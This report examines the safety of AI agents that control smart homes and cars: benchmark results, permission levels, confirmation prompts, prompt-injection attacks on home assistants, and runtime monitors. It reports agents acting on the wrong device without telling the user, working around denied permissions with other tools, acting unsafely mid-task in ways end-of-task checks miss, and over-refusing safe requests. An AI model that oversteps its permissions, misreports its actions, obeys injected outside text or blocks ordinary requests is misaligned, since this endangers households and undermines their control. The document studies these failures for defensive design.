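In one failed episode, a user asked GPT-4.1 to warm the kitchen with a heat pump, but the kitchen had no heat pump. The model should have looked up the kitchen's devices and told the user that the heat pump did not exist. Instead, it operated the heat pump in the living room. Seo and colleagues classify the episode as one in which the model detected the problem but responded wrongly.

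Software further along the chain would have no grounds to reject that command. The living-room heat pump exists and accepts the setting, so a check on the form of the arguments, like Home Assistant's, would let it through. The kitchen stays cold, and the user has no reason to look in the living room. With a heat pump, the mistake mostly wastes electricity, but it could start a fire if the agent instead turned on a portable heater beside a curtain.

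Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez saw a milder version of this behaviour when they connected an agent to a real Home Assistant installation. When they asked it for information from parts of the system it had no permission to use, it tried to get the information with the tools it did have, and failed. Trying another way is often useful when the task is to find a file, but in a home it can start the wrong device.

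Seo and colleagues trained two open models on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1. The share of impossible requests that the models handled correctly rose by up to 26 percentage points, but they became only a little better at scheduling possible ones. The researchers' explanation is that a model can handle impossible requests by imitating one pattern, which is to check the home and decline, whereas each schedule needs its own calculation.

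### Commands that take effect later

When an agent sends a command for immediate action, it usually finds out at once if the command is invalid. In SimuHome, over 40% of the successful episodes with explicit commands included an invalid first attempt that the agent then corrected. When an agent schedules a command, the software confirms only that it has stored the schedule, and the agent receives no error if the command later fails. An oven scheduled to turn off could therefore stay on.

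Seo and colleagues told the agent to review its schedule before and after it ran, but this hardly helped. The agent recovered from at most 18.5% of its errors when an action depended on another device finishing, and from none when two devices had to finish together. It recovered in 55% to 67% of cases when the software immediately reported that its scheduled commands had failed.

Seo and colleagues treat those last figures as an upper limit because a real home cannot detect every failure as it happens. It cannot detect when a command works but does the wrong thing, such as heating the wrong room. But a hub often receives a message when an oven or a lock rejects a command, and it could pass that message to the agent and the household. A maker could get part of the benefit that way without a better model.

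GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-4.1 at scheduling, but it took an average of 121 seconds to handle a feasible request to act at a set time, compared with 27 seconds for GPT-4.1. A two-minute delay is acceptable when scheduling a dishwasher to start at midnight, but not when someone is waiting for a door to open.

Agents find it harder still to handle failures elsewhere in the home. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used Claude Opus 4.7 to draft 50 cases, including power cuts, cloud outages, sensors that disagree and threats to life. They checked each case and kept 25 for testing. Average F1 scores ranged from 33% to 49% across six models and four ways of running them. GPT-5 mini, which had scored about 86% on the *HomeBench* requests, scored about 44% on these cases.

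The researchers conclude that agents working step by step handle these failures better than models that answer in one go, but the evidence is thin. The open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 43.2% to 47.1% with one step-by-step method, but the margins of error were 8 and 10 points. With the same method, Gemma 2, an older open model from Google, fell from 41.2% to 33.2%. The low scores are more convincing, although a power cut may have several reasonable responses, and checking against one list of correct commands can mark some of them wrong.

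### Recognising danger

The main tests of whether a model recognises danger use simulated household robots, which can pick things up as well as operate appliances. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these tests, called SAFEL. It separates openly harmful commands, such as heating a cat in a microwave, from ordinary requests with a hidden hazard, such as heating a chicken wrapped in foil. The robot should refuse to heat the cat, but it should heat the chicken after removing the foil.

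OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from late 2024, refused 96.3% of the openly harmful commands. It produced a safe and workable plan for only 44.75% of the ordinary requests with a hidden hazard, which was still the best result among 13 models. For 34% of these requests, it left out a necessary step, such as removing the wrapping. Another 12.25% failed because o1 made grammatical mistakes in the formal language required for its plans. Excluding these failures, which are weak evidence of how well it recognizes danger, its success rate would be about 51%.

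Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model from Meta, refused 99.1% of the harmful commands and accepted all the ordinary ones, but then produced no safe plans. It would still rank above o1 on refusal scores alone.

Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) found far fewer refusals in *SafeAgentBench*. Of its 750 tasks, 450 are hazardous, covering ten kinds of harm to people and property, and 300 are safe tasks for comparison. They tested nine agent designs, mainly with GPT-4, so the scores are now out of date. The most cautious design, ReAct, which has the model reason before each step, refused 10% of the detailed hazardous commands, and most of the others refused none.

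The models differ, but much of the gap between 10% and 96% probably comes from what the researchers asked them to do. SAFEL's refusal test gives the model a command and a description of the scene, and requires it only to accept or refuse. Yin and colleagues asked for a plan and deliberately left out any hint about safety. A home agent that receives a request and a list of tools is in much the same position as the models in their test. A manufacturer that wants the model to judge danger should ask it to do so explicitly and test whether its judgements are sound.

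Wording also affected how often agents refused. Yin and colleagues wrote four versions of some hazards, from vague to concrete. ReAct with GPT-4 refused 48% of the vaguest versions, such as "Causing harm to property", but only 19% of the most concrete, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on, which are closer to what households ask for.

An agent can also avoid doing harm simply because it is bad at its job. One design, CoELA, refused nothing, yet it completed only 16% of the detailed hazardous commands. To separate caution from incompetence, Yin and colleagues compared each agent's results on safe and hazardous tasks that it had not refused. If θ is the share of safe tasks it completes, and α is the share of hazardous tasks in which it detects the danger and fails on purpose, then:

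share of hazardous tasks completed = θ(1 − α)

An agent that completes 80% of the safe tasks and 60% of the hazardous ones would have an α of 0.25. The method assumes that both sets are equally hard and counts any shortfall on the hazardous set as caution, so it may overstate the agent's caution. All nine designs failed at hazardous tasks more often through poor planning than through refusal or deliberate failure. A model that plans better but is no better at recognising danger would therefore complete more of the hazardous tasks.

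Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BeSafe-Bench*, report on newer models and count completion and safety together. Nobody in their scenarios has bad intentions. GPT-5, planning for a simulated household robot, produced these results:

| | No unsafe action | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 24.84% | 40.99% |
| Task not completed | 5.59% | 28.57% |

Li and colleagues rewrote ordinary tasks to add a hazard to each one. GPT-5 completed about 66% of these tasks, but it did only 38% of the completed ones safely. These figures measure how a model behaves when a hazard is present, so they do not mean that a home agent would act dangerously in most of its work.

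Some agents were safe at the end of a task but not during it. One version of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, met 74% of the safety conditions that applied at the end but only 9% of those that applied during the task. The home simulators SimuHome and SMH-Bench can miss such failures because they mostly check the state of the devices at the end or at a set time. An agent could leave a heater running in an empty house all afternoon, switch it off before the check and still pass.

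### The cost of refusing too much

A manufacturer could respond to these results by making the agent refuse more often. Yin and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4 inspect each planned step and stop the robot if the step seemed unsafe. The filter blocked some of the detailed hazardous commands, but it also rejected many safe tasks. It made almost no difference on longer tasks with a hidden hazard.

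Because dangerous requests are rare in most homes, a filter that wrongly refuses even a small share of safe requests can block more safe requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a household makes 1,000 requests, two of which are dangerous, and the filter catches both but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. The household gets about 50 needless refusals, or 25 for every danger avoided. People may then turn off the filter or operate the device through an app without one.

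Refusing a request can also be dangerous. The driver of the Lynk & Co Z20 needed the headlights back on, and someone in a house full of smoke may need the door unlocked. A test of caution should therefore report both how many dangerous requests the agent catches and how many safe ones it rejects under the same settings.

In SAFEL, all 13 models accepted every ordinary request with a hidden hazard, which is reassuring because it means they did not refuse requests just for mentioning an appliance such as a microwave. They had more trouble with what to do after accepting.

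An agent can often resolve uncertainty by looking something up. On SMH-Bench's vague requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.3% when it had to answer immediately from a summary of the home, and 91.3% when it could query the devices first. Checking whether a room is already warm doesn't inconvenience the user the way an unnecessary question or refusal does.

### From simulated robots to hubs and appliances

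Seo and colleagues consider moving around a home and handling objects to be a fundamentally different problem from controlling devices, which is a good reason not to apply the robot percentages to a hub. But in the robot tests, models accepted reasonable requests and missed something that had to happen first, and that failure matters for hubs too. A model that fails to account for the foil when planning for a robot may also fail to check the oven before a remote start.

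The correct response can differ between a robot and a home hub, though. SAFEL counts a refusal as a mistake because a robot can take the foil off the chicken. A hub can't, so if it knows about the foil, it should ask someone to remove it or decline to start the microwave. An agent trained to do well on SAFEL might learn not to refuse in cases where a hub should.

A hub also has less information than the model in SAFEL, which gets a written description of the scene. That description might mention that a sandwich wrapper is flammable. An ordinary toaster doesn't report such details, and neither does the oven with the tray inside. But a real appliance may have a temperature limit or a door switch that blocks a bad command. The error rate for a finished product could therefore be higher or lower than for the simulated robot.

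The simulators also leave things out. Son and colleagues acknowledge that their symbolic simulation omits sensor noise and the physics of movement. The simulator behind SafeAgentBench has no "wet" state, so it cannot register a spill. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether some plans would work. Its judgements agreed with people's about 90% of the time, which is good enough to compare agents but leaves many individual verdicts in doubt.

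Home simulators use realistic device commands but cover few physical dangers. Seo and colleagues list effects between rooms and between devices as possible extensions of SimuHome. Without these effects, a test would miss a case where a heater warms a room until another rule opens the window. SMH-Bench mentions SmartBench, a separate 2026 test with abnormal device states, which comes closer to testing for danger in a home that an agent controls through a hub. In *DomusMind*, Xu, Wan and Xue point out that most smart-home tests reset the home after every episode. Such tests cannot show whether an agent gets worse over months as the family's preferences change and devices become less reliable.

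None of these tests involves a moving car, where errors in spoken commands have to be measured together with delay.

A maker can fill some of the gaps by turning hazards from its own analysis into test cases in a device simulator, such as the tray in the oven, the closed garage door and the heater in an empty room. Each case would include many phrasings of the request and the sensor data that the real product would have. The maker would then count how often the agent sends the unsafe command, and how often it refuses the same request when the oven is empty or the garage door is open.

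## Who may command what, and when a person must confirm

An owner at the front door may reasonably ask the house to unlock it, but the same request from a stranger at an open window should have no effect. Authority over a device therefore depends on the requester, the function and the situation. The requester can be a person, an automation, another agent or an unidentified voice. The function is a single action, such as unlocking, because a household may be happy for almost anyone to lock a door but not to unlock it. The situation includes who is at home, the time of day and whether the car is moving.

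### How people divide up authority at home

*Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)* (He, Golla and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 425 people in the United States about who should be able to use 22 functions of home devices. The possible users were a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour. Averaged over all functions, 93.5% of participants would always give access to a spouse, 10.3% to a babysitter and 0.7% to a neighbour.

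Answers also differed between functions of the same device. Averaged over the six kinds of user, 32.5% of respondents would never let the person play music through a voice assistant, and 59.7% would never let them order goods through it. Answers also depended on the situation. Two thirds said a babysitter should sometimes be able to answer the doorbell through the system, since the parents are out. Some of these situations are hard for software to detect. Schuster, Shmatikov and Tromer (2018), in *Situational Access Control in the Internet of Things*, point out that a system may need several devices to determine even whether the user is at home.

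Each participant judged only one function, so the result for each function is based on about 19 people. The 94.7% who would never let an 8-year-old shop online were probably 18 people out of 19. The participants were also online survey workers, some of whom had never owned such devices. The broad pattern is more reliable than any one percentage. It fits the argument in *Say What You Mean* (2025), a paper on setting permissions in ordinary language, that fixed roles work badly when access should depend on context.

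No household will write all these rules itself, so the maker has to supply sensible defaults. The study by He and colleagues covered 22 functions and six kinds of user, which make 132 pairs. It also covered eight circumstances, such as the time and the user's location. If each circumstance had only two values, there would be 33,792 combinations.

### Four levels of authority

The table below lists proposed defaults of this kind for assistants that operate device functions. A maker would adjust them after its own hazard analysis.

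| Level | What the agent may do | In a home | In a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to use | Act at once for anyone present | Switch lights in an occupied room; turn the oven off | Turn the headlights on |
| Reversible with notice | Act, tell the people affected and offer a way to undo it | Set the thermostat within the household's limits; lock the front door | Open a window partway for someone in the car |
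| Confirmation required | Prepare the command and wait for a person with authority | Start the oven after someone has checked it; unlock the front door | Close a window with passengers aboard; open one in an empty parked car |
| Never available to the agent | Nothing, so a person must use another control | Start an unchecked oven; create a lock code; delete the lock's log | Turn the headlights off outside Park; steer |

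When a script contains several commands, the strictest level among them should apply to the whole script. If the hub can't tell who is asking or what the situation is, it should use the stricter level.

Most devices appear in the table more than once because opposite commands carry different risks. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a security study of Google's assistants, supports the general order. It rates the harm from turning off the lights or activating a boiler as moderate, from opening a window as severe because a burglar could get in, and from taking over a moving car as critical. A single rating for each action can still mislead, since darkness that is only a nuisance to someone on a sofa is dangerous to someone on a staircase. The table therefore lets only people in the room control the lights freely.

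A thermostat setting of 10 degrees can harm a baby or a frail person who cannot change it back. Rooms cool slowly, so a notice to another adult usually leaves time to correct the mistake. Thermostat commands could therefore arguably be allowed without confirmation too, but any command outside the household's limits should need it.

Remote preheating is a selling point for some connected ovens, and a ban would annoy people who want dinner soon after they get home. To avoid heating a plastic tray left inside, a maker can let someone look into the oven before leaving and then press a button on it to confirm that it may start later. Opening the oven door would cancel that permission.

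Unlocking the front door is more dangerous than locking it, although locking it can shut out someone who has stepped into the garden without a key. If that person can get help, the agent may lock the door by giving notice, without asking for confirmation. People inside should be able to leave without the agent, so the lock must also open by hand.

Opening a car window usually causes little harm while people are in the car, but closing one can trap a child's hand or neck. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) tells passengers in its driverless taxi to check for this danger before they raise a window. An assistant cannot rely on an absent owner's approval in place of that check.

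The Lynk & Co crash is reason enough to let the assistant turn the headlights off only when the car is in Park. Any occupant's command to turn them on should work immediately. Steering belongs at the bottom of the table because a person cannot correct a car's path many times a second by speaking. A driving system that uses a language model needs separate evidence that it can drive, which permission settings cannot provide.

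The last level also includes some commands that move nothing. He and colleagues contrast a babysitter who unlocks the door once with one who creates a rule that unlocks it whenever anyone rings the doorbell, which keeps working after the babysitter has gone home. They also found that 76.8% of participants would never let others delete a lock's activity log, and some refused even a spouse. An agent that could delete the log could remove evidence of its own mistakes.

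### How software enforces the levels at home

The simplest way to stop an agent from controlling a device is to leave the device off the list that the model receives. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* says owners must select devices for voice control so that nobody operates locks and garage doors by accident. Home Assistant (2024) applied the same selection to language models when it let them control devices.

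The selection may start out wider than an owner expects. Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* describes every device as opt-in. However, Linwood reports in a post on the project's forum, *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, that the default selection included one of two door locks. In another forum thread, *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, a user describes adding a network switch and finding 69 of its ports and interfaces on the list. These users may have had older versions or unusual settings. An owner can check the list after adding each device, which takes a minute and is worth doing for a lock.

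Home Assistant's list works by device, so it can't allow the model to lock a door without also allowing it to unlock the door. An owner can instead leave the lock off the list and give the model a script that only locks. But if the owner exposes a "welcome home" script that unlocks the door, the model can accidentally be given the ability to open a lock that isn't on its list.

Coarse permissions are an old problem in home systems. *KRATOS* (2019), a proposal for homes with several users, reports that most platforms at the time gave a user either full control or none. *Tyche* (2018) describes how Samsung's SmartThings gave outside apps access to groups of similar functions. Such grouping suits menus better than safety rules because similar functions, such as locking and unlocking a door, can carry very different risks.

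A developer can also bypass the list. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found Home Assistant's interface for models too limited because it excluded administrative tasks, so they connected their agent through a broader one. They gave the agent a temporary access token that the user could revoke, blocked its access to the operating system, and left all critical devices out of the test home. A household that copied the broad access but kept its real locks connected would lose much of that protection.

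Matter adds permissions on the device itself. The Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide*, written for developers who use the standard's shared source code, lists four main privileges:

- View, to read the device's state.
- Operate, to use its main functions.
- Manage, to change its lasting configuration as well.
- Administer, to change who has access.

Each privilege includes the weaker ones. By default, a controller needs Operate to send a command, though some commands require a stronger privilege. In *Add unbolt support to door lock cluster*, a change to the Matter SDK's lock software, setting a new credential requires Administer, but the new command to withdraw the bolt specifies no privilege and so requires only Operate, which is weaker. A hub can therefore use the same privilege to switch a lamp and withdraw a bolt. The lock identifies the hub, not the person who spoke to it, so the hub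 has to apply most of the four levels itself.

Matter locks can also be set to require a PIN for remote operation. A lock with this setting on must refuse access when a command arrives without a PIN, according to a rule from the specification quoted by a user called shun1017 in Google's Nest forum. The user was asking how to turn the setting on with Google's products. The setting protects a household only if its hub supports it, and in *PIN support in Matter*, another forum request, an owner asks the maker of the Homey hub to add the feature.

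A PIN shows that a person approved an action only if the person enters it each time, preferably in a part of the phone app that the model can neither read nor fill in. The Homey owner would like the hub to store a PIN and attach it to commands. The lock would accept those commands, but the PIN would prove only that they came through the hub. If the agent can cause the hub to attach the PIN, an agent that has misunderstood a request can open the door as easily as it could without a PIN.

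Speaking the code aloud is less secure than typing it on a phone. He et al. note that spoken passwords are often insecure, and in a home, children and guests can hear the code and repeat it. The code may also end up in a transcript. A spoken code still stops a stranger who has never heard it, and it blocks commands that come from a television. He et al. mention a Burger King advertisement that set off Google's speakers and an episode of *South Park* that put items in viewers' Amazon shopping carts. For a front door, a code typed on a phone is the better choice.

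### Limits in cars and robotaxis

Cars have an advantage here because they can apply rules based on their speed or whether they are in Park, without identifying the speaker. In Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, riders can open the trunk when the car is in Park for a pick-up or drop-off. The effect of the emergency door release depends on speed. Pulling its lever fully upward normally makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can, but at highway speed the car may pull over instead because a sudden stop could cause a crash.

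Some comfort functions also have a safety role, which an engineer would miss by classifying them as harmless. Riders in the Cybercab can set the temperature and fan speed, but they cannot switch the climate system off completely, and Tesla says air may keep flowing to help maintain visibility for the car.

The Cybercab's door control is also a good example of confirmation by action. If the car detects something in the door's path, it will not open the door automatically. A rider who sees that the way is clear can touch and hold an icon to open it, and the door stops when the rider lets go. The rider can therefore change their mind while the door is moving, which a spoken "yes" does not allow.

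Robotaxi operators keep passenger controls separate from the steering. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes a Gemini assistant for its new vehicle that can adjust the cabin, answer questions about the journey and request a pullover. The assistant can't otherwise affect the vehicle's movement or route, receives no real-time driving data, and stays inactive until a rider presses an icon. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes the assistant as entirely independent of the driving system. These are the companies' own accounts, but the design is sensible because passengers can ask to stop while the driving system finds a safe place to do so.

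Cybercab riders have similar powers. They can use the touchscreen, buttons and phone app to adjust climate, seats and windows and to ask the car to pull over, but they can change the destination only in the app. In cars that people own, Tesla's summer 2026 update lets the Grok assistant adjust the climate, make calls and open the glovebox, in addition to handling navigation, Electrek reports. Grok could not operate the car at all when Tesla introduced it a year earlier. Each new function needs an entry in the table before the update goes out.

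### Why the origin of an instruction matters

These permissions depend on the system knowing where an instruction came from. A language model receives the owner's request and the text of an incoming message in the same input, and the wording does not reliably show which part has authority. When a prompt injection makes the model obey an outsider's text, the outsider gets whatever authority the owner gave the agent, without needing a password or key.

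An agent that mistakes outside text for a command from its owner may leak a document on a computer, but in a home or a car it can open a door while the family is asleep. These agents routinely receive outside text. Gemini in cars with Google's software, for example, can summarise incoming text messages for the driver, according to Google's *Now Available*. A hazard analysis limited to the owner's commands will therefore miss the risk from anyone who can send the owner a message.

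Nassi and colleagues showed that this danger exists in finished products by using outside text to make an assistant operate devices in a home. They informed Google in February 2025. That June, Google said it had added several layers of defence, including more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and software that detects injected instructions. It called the attack techniques theoretical, although the researchers had given it videos of them working.

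Google said it had validated the defences through extensive internal testing. The researchers initially rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and estimated that such defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. These ratings are expert judgements and don't measure how often attacks still succeed. In June 2026, *Google Gemini security flaw lets hackers hijack your Android phone via WhatsApp* (Caswell, 2026) reported another prompt-injection flaw, this time affecting phones. Makers should design home agents on the assumption that some injected text will get past the detector.

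### Keeping outside data from choosing actions

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey the defences in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and argue that prompt injection, tool misuse and corrupted memory often share one cause, the system's failure to keep data separate from control. They favour limits built into the software over written instructions telling the model to behave safely. Telling a model to ignore commands in messages may help, but the model still has to distinguish data from commands each time.

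One design divides the work among components with different privileges. Suppose an owner asks the agent to read Anna's latest message and set the heating to the temperature she suggests. A planning program receives only the owner's request and fixes the steps: read one message, extract one temperature, set one thermostat. A separate model reads the message, but it has no tools and can return only a number. Ordinary software checks that the number is within the household's limits and then sends the command.

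If Anna's message contains an instruction to unlock the door, the second model cannot pass it on, because it can return only a number. The message can still affect the temperature, so someone writing in Anna's name could make the house warmer than the owner wants. The design limits an outsider to choosing a value that the owner agreed to take from the message. It works less well for open requests such as "do whatever Anna asks", where the owner lets the message determine the action.

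A simpler defence is to remove tools after the agent has read outside material. An agent that has just summarised a web page could still control the lights but not the lock until the owner makes a new request in a clean session. Some people will find this irritating. The defence also fails if the agent saves part of the page in its long-term memory, and Jing and colleagues cite several studies in which planted content outlasted the original conversation. The memory must therefore record where each entry came from, and the agent should never treat an outsider's entry as authorisation for a physical command.

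Images need the same treatment as text. Jing and colleagues cite work in which written instructions inside images got past safeguards designed for text. If a doorbell camera feeds a language model, anyone can show the model written instructions by holding up a sign.

Cryptographic signatures help with messages between systems. If a hub accepts only commands signed by the owner's phone app, text in a message cannot forge that signature. But the signature proves only that the app sent the command. If the agent runs inside the app and can trigger the signature, an injected instruction will arrive correctly signed. Approval therefore has to happen where the agent cannot trigger it, as with the PIN.

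Most of the work in the survey is on agents that browse the web, write code or handle files, so its results do not show how well these defences would work in a house. Homes may be easier to protect in one respect, since a thermostat needs only a few kinds of value. Requests that ask the agent to read freely and then act are harder to secure, and a maker can decide not to offer them for locks and ovens.

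### Does a confirmation make a command safe?

Google responded to prompt injection partly by adding more confirmations, and many makers would probably do the same after an accident. Asking a person to confirm reduces the risk only if the person notices errors. If an agent tried to unlock the wrong door once in 1,000 requests and people caught four fifths of these mistakes, the wrong door would still open once in 5,000 requests, or once in 1,000 if people approved everything.

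When prompts are frequent, people are likely to approve them out of habit without reading them. He et al. cite research on smartphones in which users did not always pay attention to permission requests. If one prompt in 500 concerns a wrong command, a person who always answers "yes" is right 499 times out of 500 and learns to stop reading. Direct evidence on confirmations for home agents would be more convincing than this analogy with phones. Makers could collect it by inserting deliberately wrong prompts into a trial with dummy devices and counting how many people approve them.

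A confirmation prompt should also name the device and the action. "Shall I go ahead?" does not identify the heater the agent has chosen. In the SimuHome episode where GPT-4.1 warmed the living room instead of the kitchen, the prompt "Turn on the living-room heat pump?" would probably have exposed the error. Ordinary software should generate the prompt from the actual tool call, because a prompt written by the model may repeat the model's mistake or be influenced by an outsider's text. Even an accurate prompt cannot warn of a hazard that no sensor has detected, such as a plastic tray.

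When an agent asks for confirmation, it also matters who says "yes", because a speaker that accepts any voice will accept a child's. He and colleagues found that, at the time of their study, home products used voice recognition to personalise answers, not for security. On average, 69.4% of their participants would never let an 8-year-old use a given function, often because they feared the child would misuse it or get hurt.

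A confirmation request sent to a parent's phone reaches someone with the authority to approve it, but the parent may be in a meeting across town, unable to see the oven. The babysitter can see it but lacks the authority. For a remote unlock, a picture from the doorbell camera may give the parent enough information to decide. For an oven, the system needs the babysitter to check it as well as the parent's permission. A household can grant permission that expires at the end of the evening, as some smart locks already allow for guests.

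Family status should not permanently settle what a person may command. Almost everyone in the study trusted a spouse, but He and colleagues list abusive partners among the threats in a connected home. After a separation, the person who leaves may still have an account that can approve an unlock. Owners need to be able to revoke that authority quickly, and the lock should log who approved what.

Confirmation works worst for the driver of a moving car. If the assistant takes two seconds to ask, the driver one second to answer and the system another second to respond, a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 111 metres, and the driver spends part of that time thinking about the question. The assistant should either carry out a request about the headlights immediately or refuse it, and the same applies to most other commands in a moving car. A passenger in a robotaxi has more time to answer.

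Confirmation is still useful, mainly for actions that are rare, can wait and are hard to reverse. A household that makes 40 requests a day and must approve each one will see 14,600 prompts a year. If the agent asks only before unlocking the door for visitors and starting the oven, and these come up twice a week, the household will see about 100 prompts a year and have a reasonable chance of reading them. A parent can take 20 seconds to look at a visitor's picture because the visitor can wait, and the check matters because locking the door again does not help once a burglar is inside.

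A confirmation prompt should name the exact device and action and go to someone who has authority and can judge the situation. If nobody answers, the prompt should expire, and the agent has to treat the silence as a refusal. Approval should cover only the command on the screen, so that a "yes" to opening the door for a courier at noon does not let the agent open it again at one o'clock.

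## Independent checks between the model and the device

A confirmation prompt depends on a person who may be asleep, distracted or wrong. Software or hardware outside the model can check every command at any hour. Engineers call such a check a runtime monitor, and the set of device states and commands it permits is the safety envelope. The argument for relying on a monitor has two premises and a conclusion:

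- Nobody can show that the model gives dangerous commands rarely enough.
- A much simpler component can keep the device inside its safety envelope, whatever the model does.
- The claim that the device is safe should therefore rest on the simpler component.

The argument is strong for a water heater but weaker for a front door, because no sensor measures whether the person outside is welcome.

### How rare dangerous commands would have to be

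IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard for electronic control systems, gives an idea of what "rarely enough" means. For a safety function in frequent or continuous use, the standard's least demanding level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A household that makes 40 requests a day would make about 167,000 requests in that time. The best model in SMH-Bench got 6% of single commands wrong. If only one in a hundred of those errors were dangerous, the household would get a dangerous command about every 1,700 requests, about 100 times the rate that level allows.

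The one-in-a-hundred share is a guess, because no benchmark measures it. The comparison shows only the scale of the problem, because the standard's rates apply to random hardware failures. To control software mistakes, the standard sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and test the software, but a maker that buys a language model from a supplier cannot inspect that work.

Many functions don't need a very low error rate. If an agent switches on the wrong reading lamp once in 50 requests, a short trial can measure that rate and most households can tolerate it. A very low rate matters for ovens, heaters, locks and cars, where a single error can injure someone.

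### The Simplex architecture

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a way to use software that nobody fully trusts. His Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller that performs well, but that nobody has proved correct, with a simple, less capable one that engineers can verify. A switching rule decides which one controls the machine.

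The rule has to switch early enough. A car travelling at 50 km/h one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. Engineers therefore distinguish the safe states, in which nothing has gone wrong, from the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. If the rule runs every Δ seconds, it allows the complex controller's command only when:

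every state the machine could reach in the next Δ seconds under that command is recoverable

Otherwise the simple controller takes over. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, it will still be in one at every later check.

This proof depends on accurate measurements, a correct prediction of what the machine could do before the next check, and a simple controller that works when needed. Engineers can test all three more easily than they can test a language model. The proof doesn't depend on how good the complex controller is or why it gave a bad command.

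### A water heater with a temperature limit

Suppose an agent may choose the temperature of a 100-litre hot-water tank, and the water must never exceed 70 degrees. The language model is the complex controller. An ordinary thermostat fixed at 60 degrees is the simple one. The monitor hands control to the thermostat when:

T + e + rt + h ≥ 70

T is the measured temperature and e is the sensor's largest possible error, here 2 degrees. The heating rate is r, and t is the longest time between a reading and the moment the power goes off, here 11 seconds. The last term, h, is the further rise from heat left in the element, here 1 degree. A 3-kilowatt element warms 100 litres by about 0.007 degrees a second, so rt is less than 0.1 degrees. The monitor must therefore switch the power off at about 66.9 degrees.

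For this tank, a better sensor would help far more than a faster monitor. A faster monitor would help far more with a heater that warms water as it flows to a shower. If the flow stops with half a litre inside and a 9-kilowatt element still on, the water warms by 4.3 degrees a second, or 47 degrees in 11 seconds. That heater needs a check many times a second, or a switch that cuts the power as soon as the flow stops.

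The monitor should also reject a request for 90 degrees when it arrives, so that the agent can tell the user. It must still check the water temperature, because the water can overheat without a bad request if the ordinary control fails.

The hot-water tank also needs a lower temperature limit. Legionella bacteria, which can cause severe pneumonia, multiply in water between roughly 20 and 45 °C. An agent told to save money might keep the tank at 40 °C for weeks, and no single reading would look alarming. The envelope must therefore cover time as well as temperature, for instance by requiring the tank to reach 60 °C at regular intervals. Water at 60 °C can scald skin within seconds, so a mixing valve should add cold water to it before it reaches the tap.

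### A car's minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies similar reasoning to driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The following car's speed is v, the speed of the car ahead is w, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the following car accelerates as hard as its rules allow (a) during the response time. It then brakes only as hard as it is guaranteed to achieve (b), while the car ahead brakes as hard as any car could (B).

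Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres a second. With ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the calculation is:

d = 13.9 + 0.25 + 103.5 − 48.2 ≈ 69 metres

The result depends heavily on the chosen values.

| Case | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Both cars at 100 km/h, values as above | 69 m |
| Response time of 2 seconds | 138 m |
| Following car certain to brake at 6 m/s² | 35 m |
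| Both cars at 50 km/h, other values as above | 23 m |

When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the monitor must start braking within half a second, whatever the driving model commands. The language model's delay doesn't affect this response, because the model has no part in it. If the car had to wait two seconds for a model to detect the danger, it would need twice the distance.

Engineers can't use the formula to work out how hard a particular car will brake on a wet road with worn tyres, so they have to assume a value. If they assume 6 m/s² and the car manages only 4, the guarantee is false. If they assume a cautious value, other drivers will keep moving into the 69-metre gap. IEEE 2846, a standard on such models, lists the kinds of assumptions the models should cover but doesn't set the values.

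The monitor also needs an accurate measurement of the gap. If it uses the same camera and software as the driving model and both miss a stationary lorry, the monitor can't check the distance to it. A separate radar makes that less likely. Even with perfect measurements, another driver can still run a red light and hit the car, because RSS aims only to stop the car from causing a crash.

### Rules for an agent's actions

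Not every hazard comes down to one temperature or distance. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, developed a small language for writing other kinds of limit. Each rule has three parts:

- The trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take or a change in its surroundings.
- The check is a condition that determines whether the rule applies.
- The enforcement is what happens then: stop the action, ask a person, carry out a prepared action or have the model reconsider.

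Before a household robot pours a liquid, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant, and stops the robot if not. Because the list contains only permitted targets, the rule protects a laptop even if nobody thought to prohibit pouring on it.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on SafeAgentBench's household tasks. Without the rules, the robot carried out 28.57% of the instructions that created a fire hazard and 78.57% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. With them, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten hazard categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a drop of about one in 13. Evaluating a household rule took about a millisecond, while an average run took almost ten seconds.

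Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous cases, and the pouring rule alone covered 96. The researchers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the zeros show that short rules can express known hazards. The zeros are much weaker evidence about hazards nobody has described.

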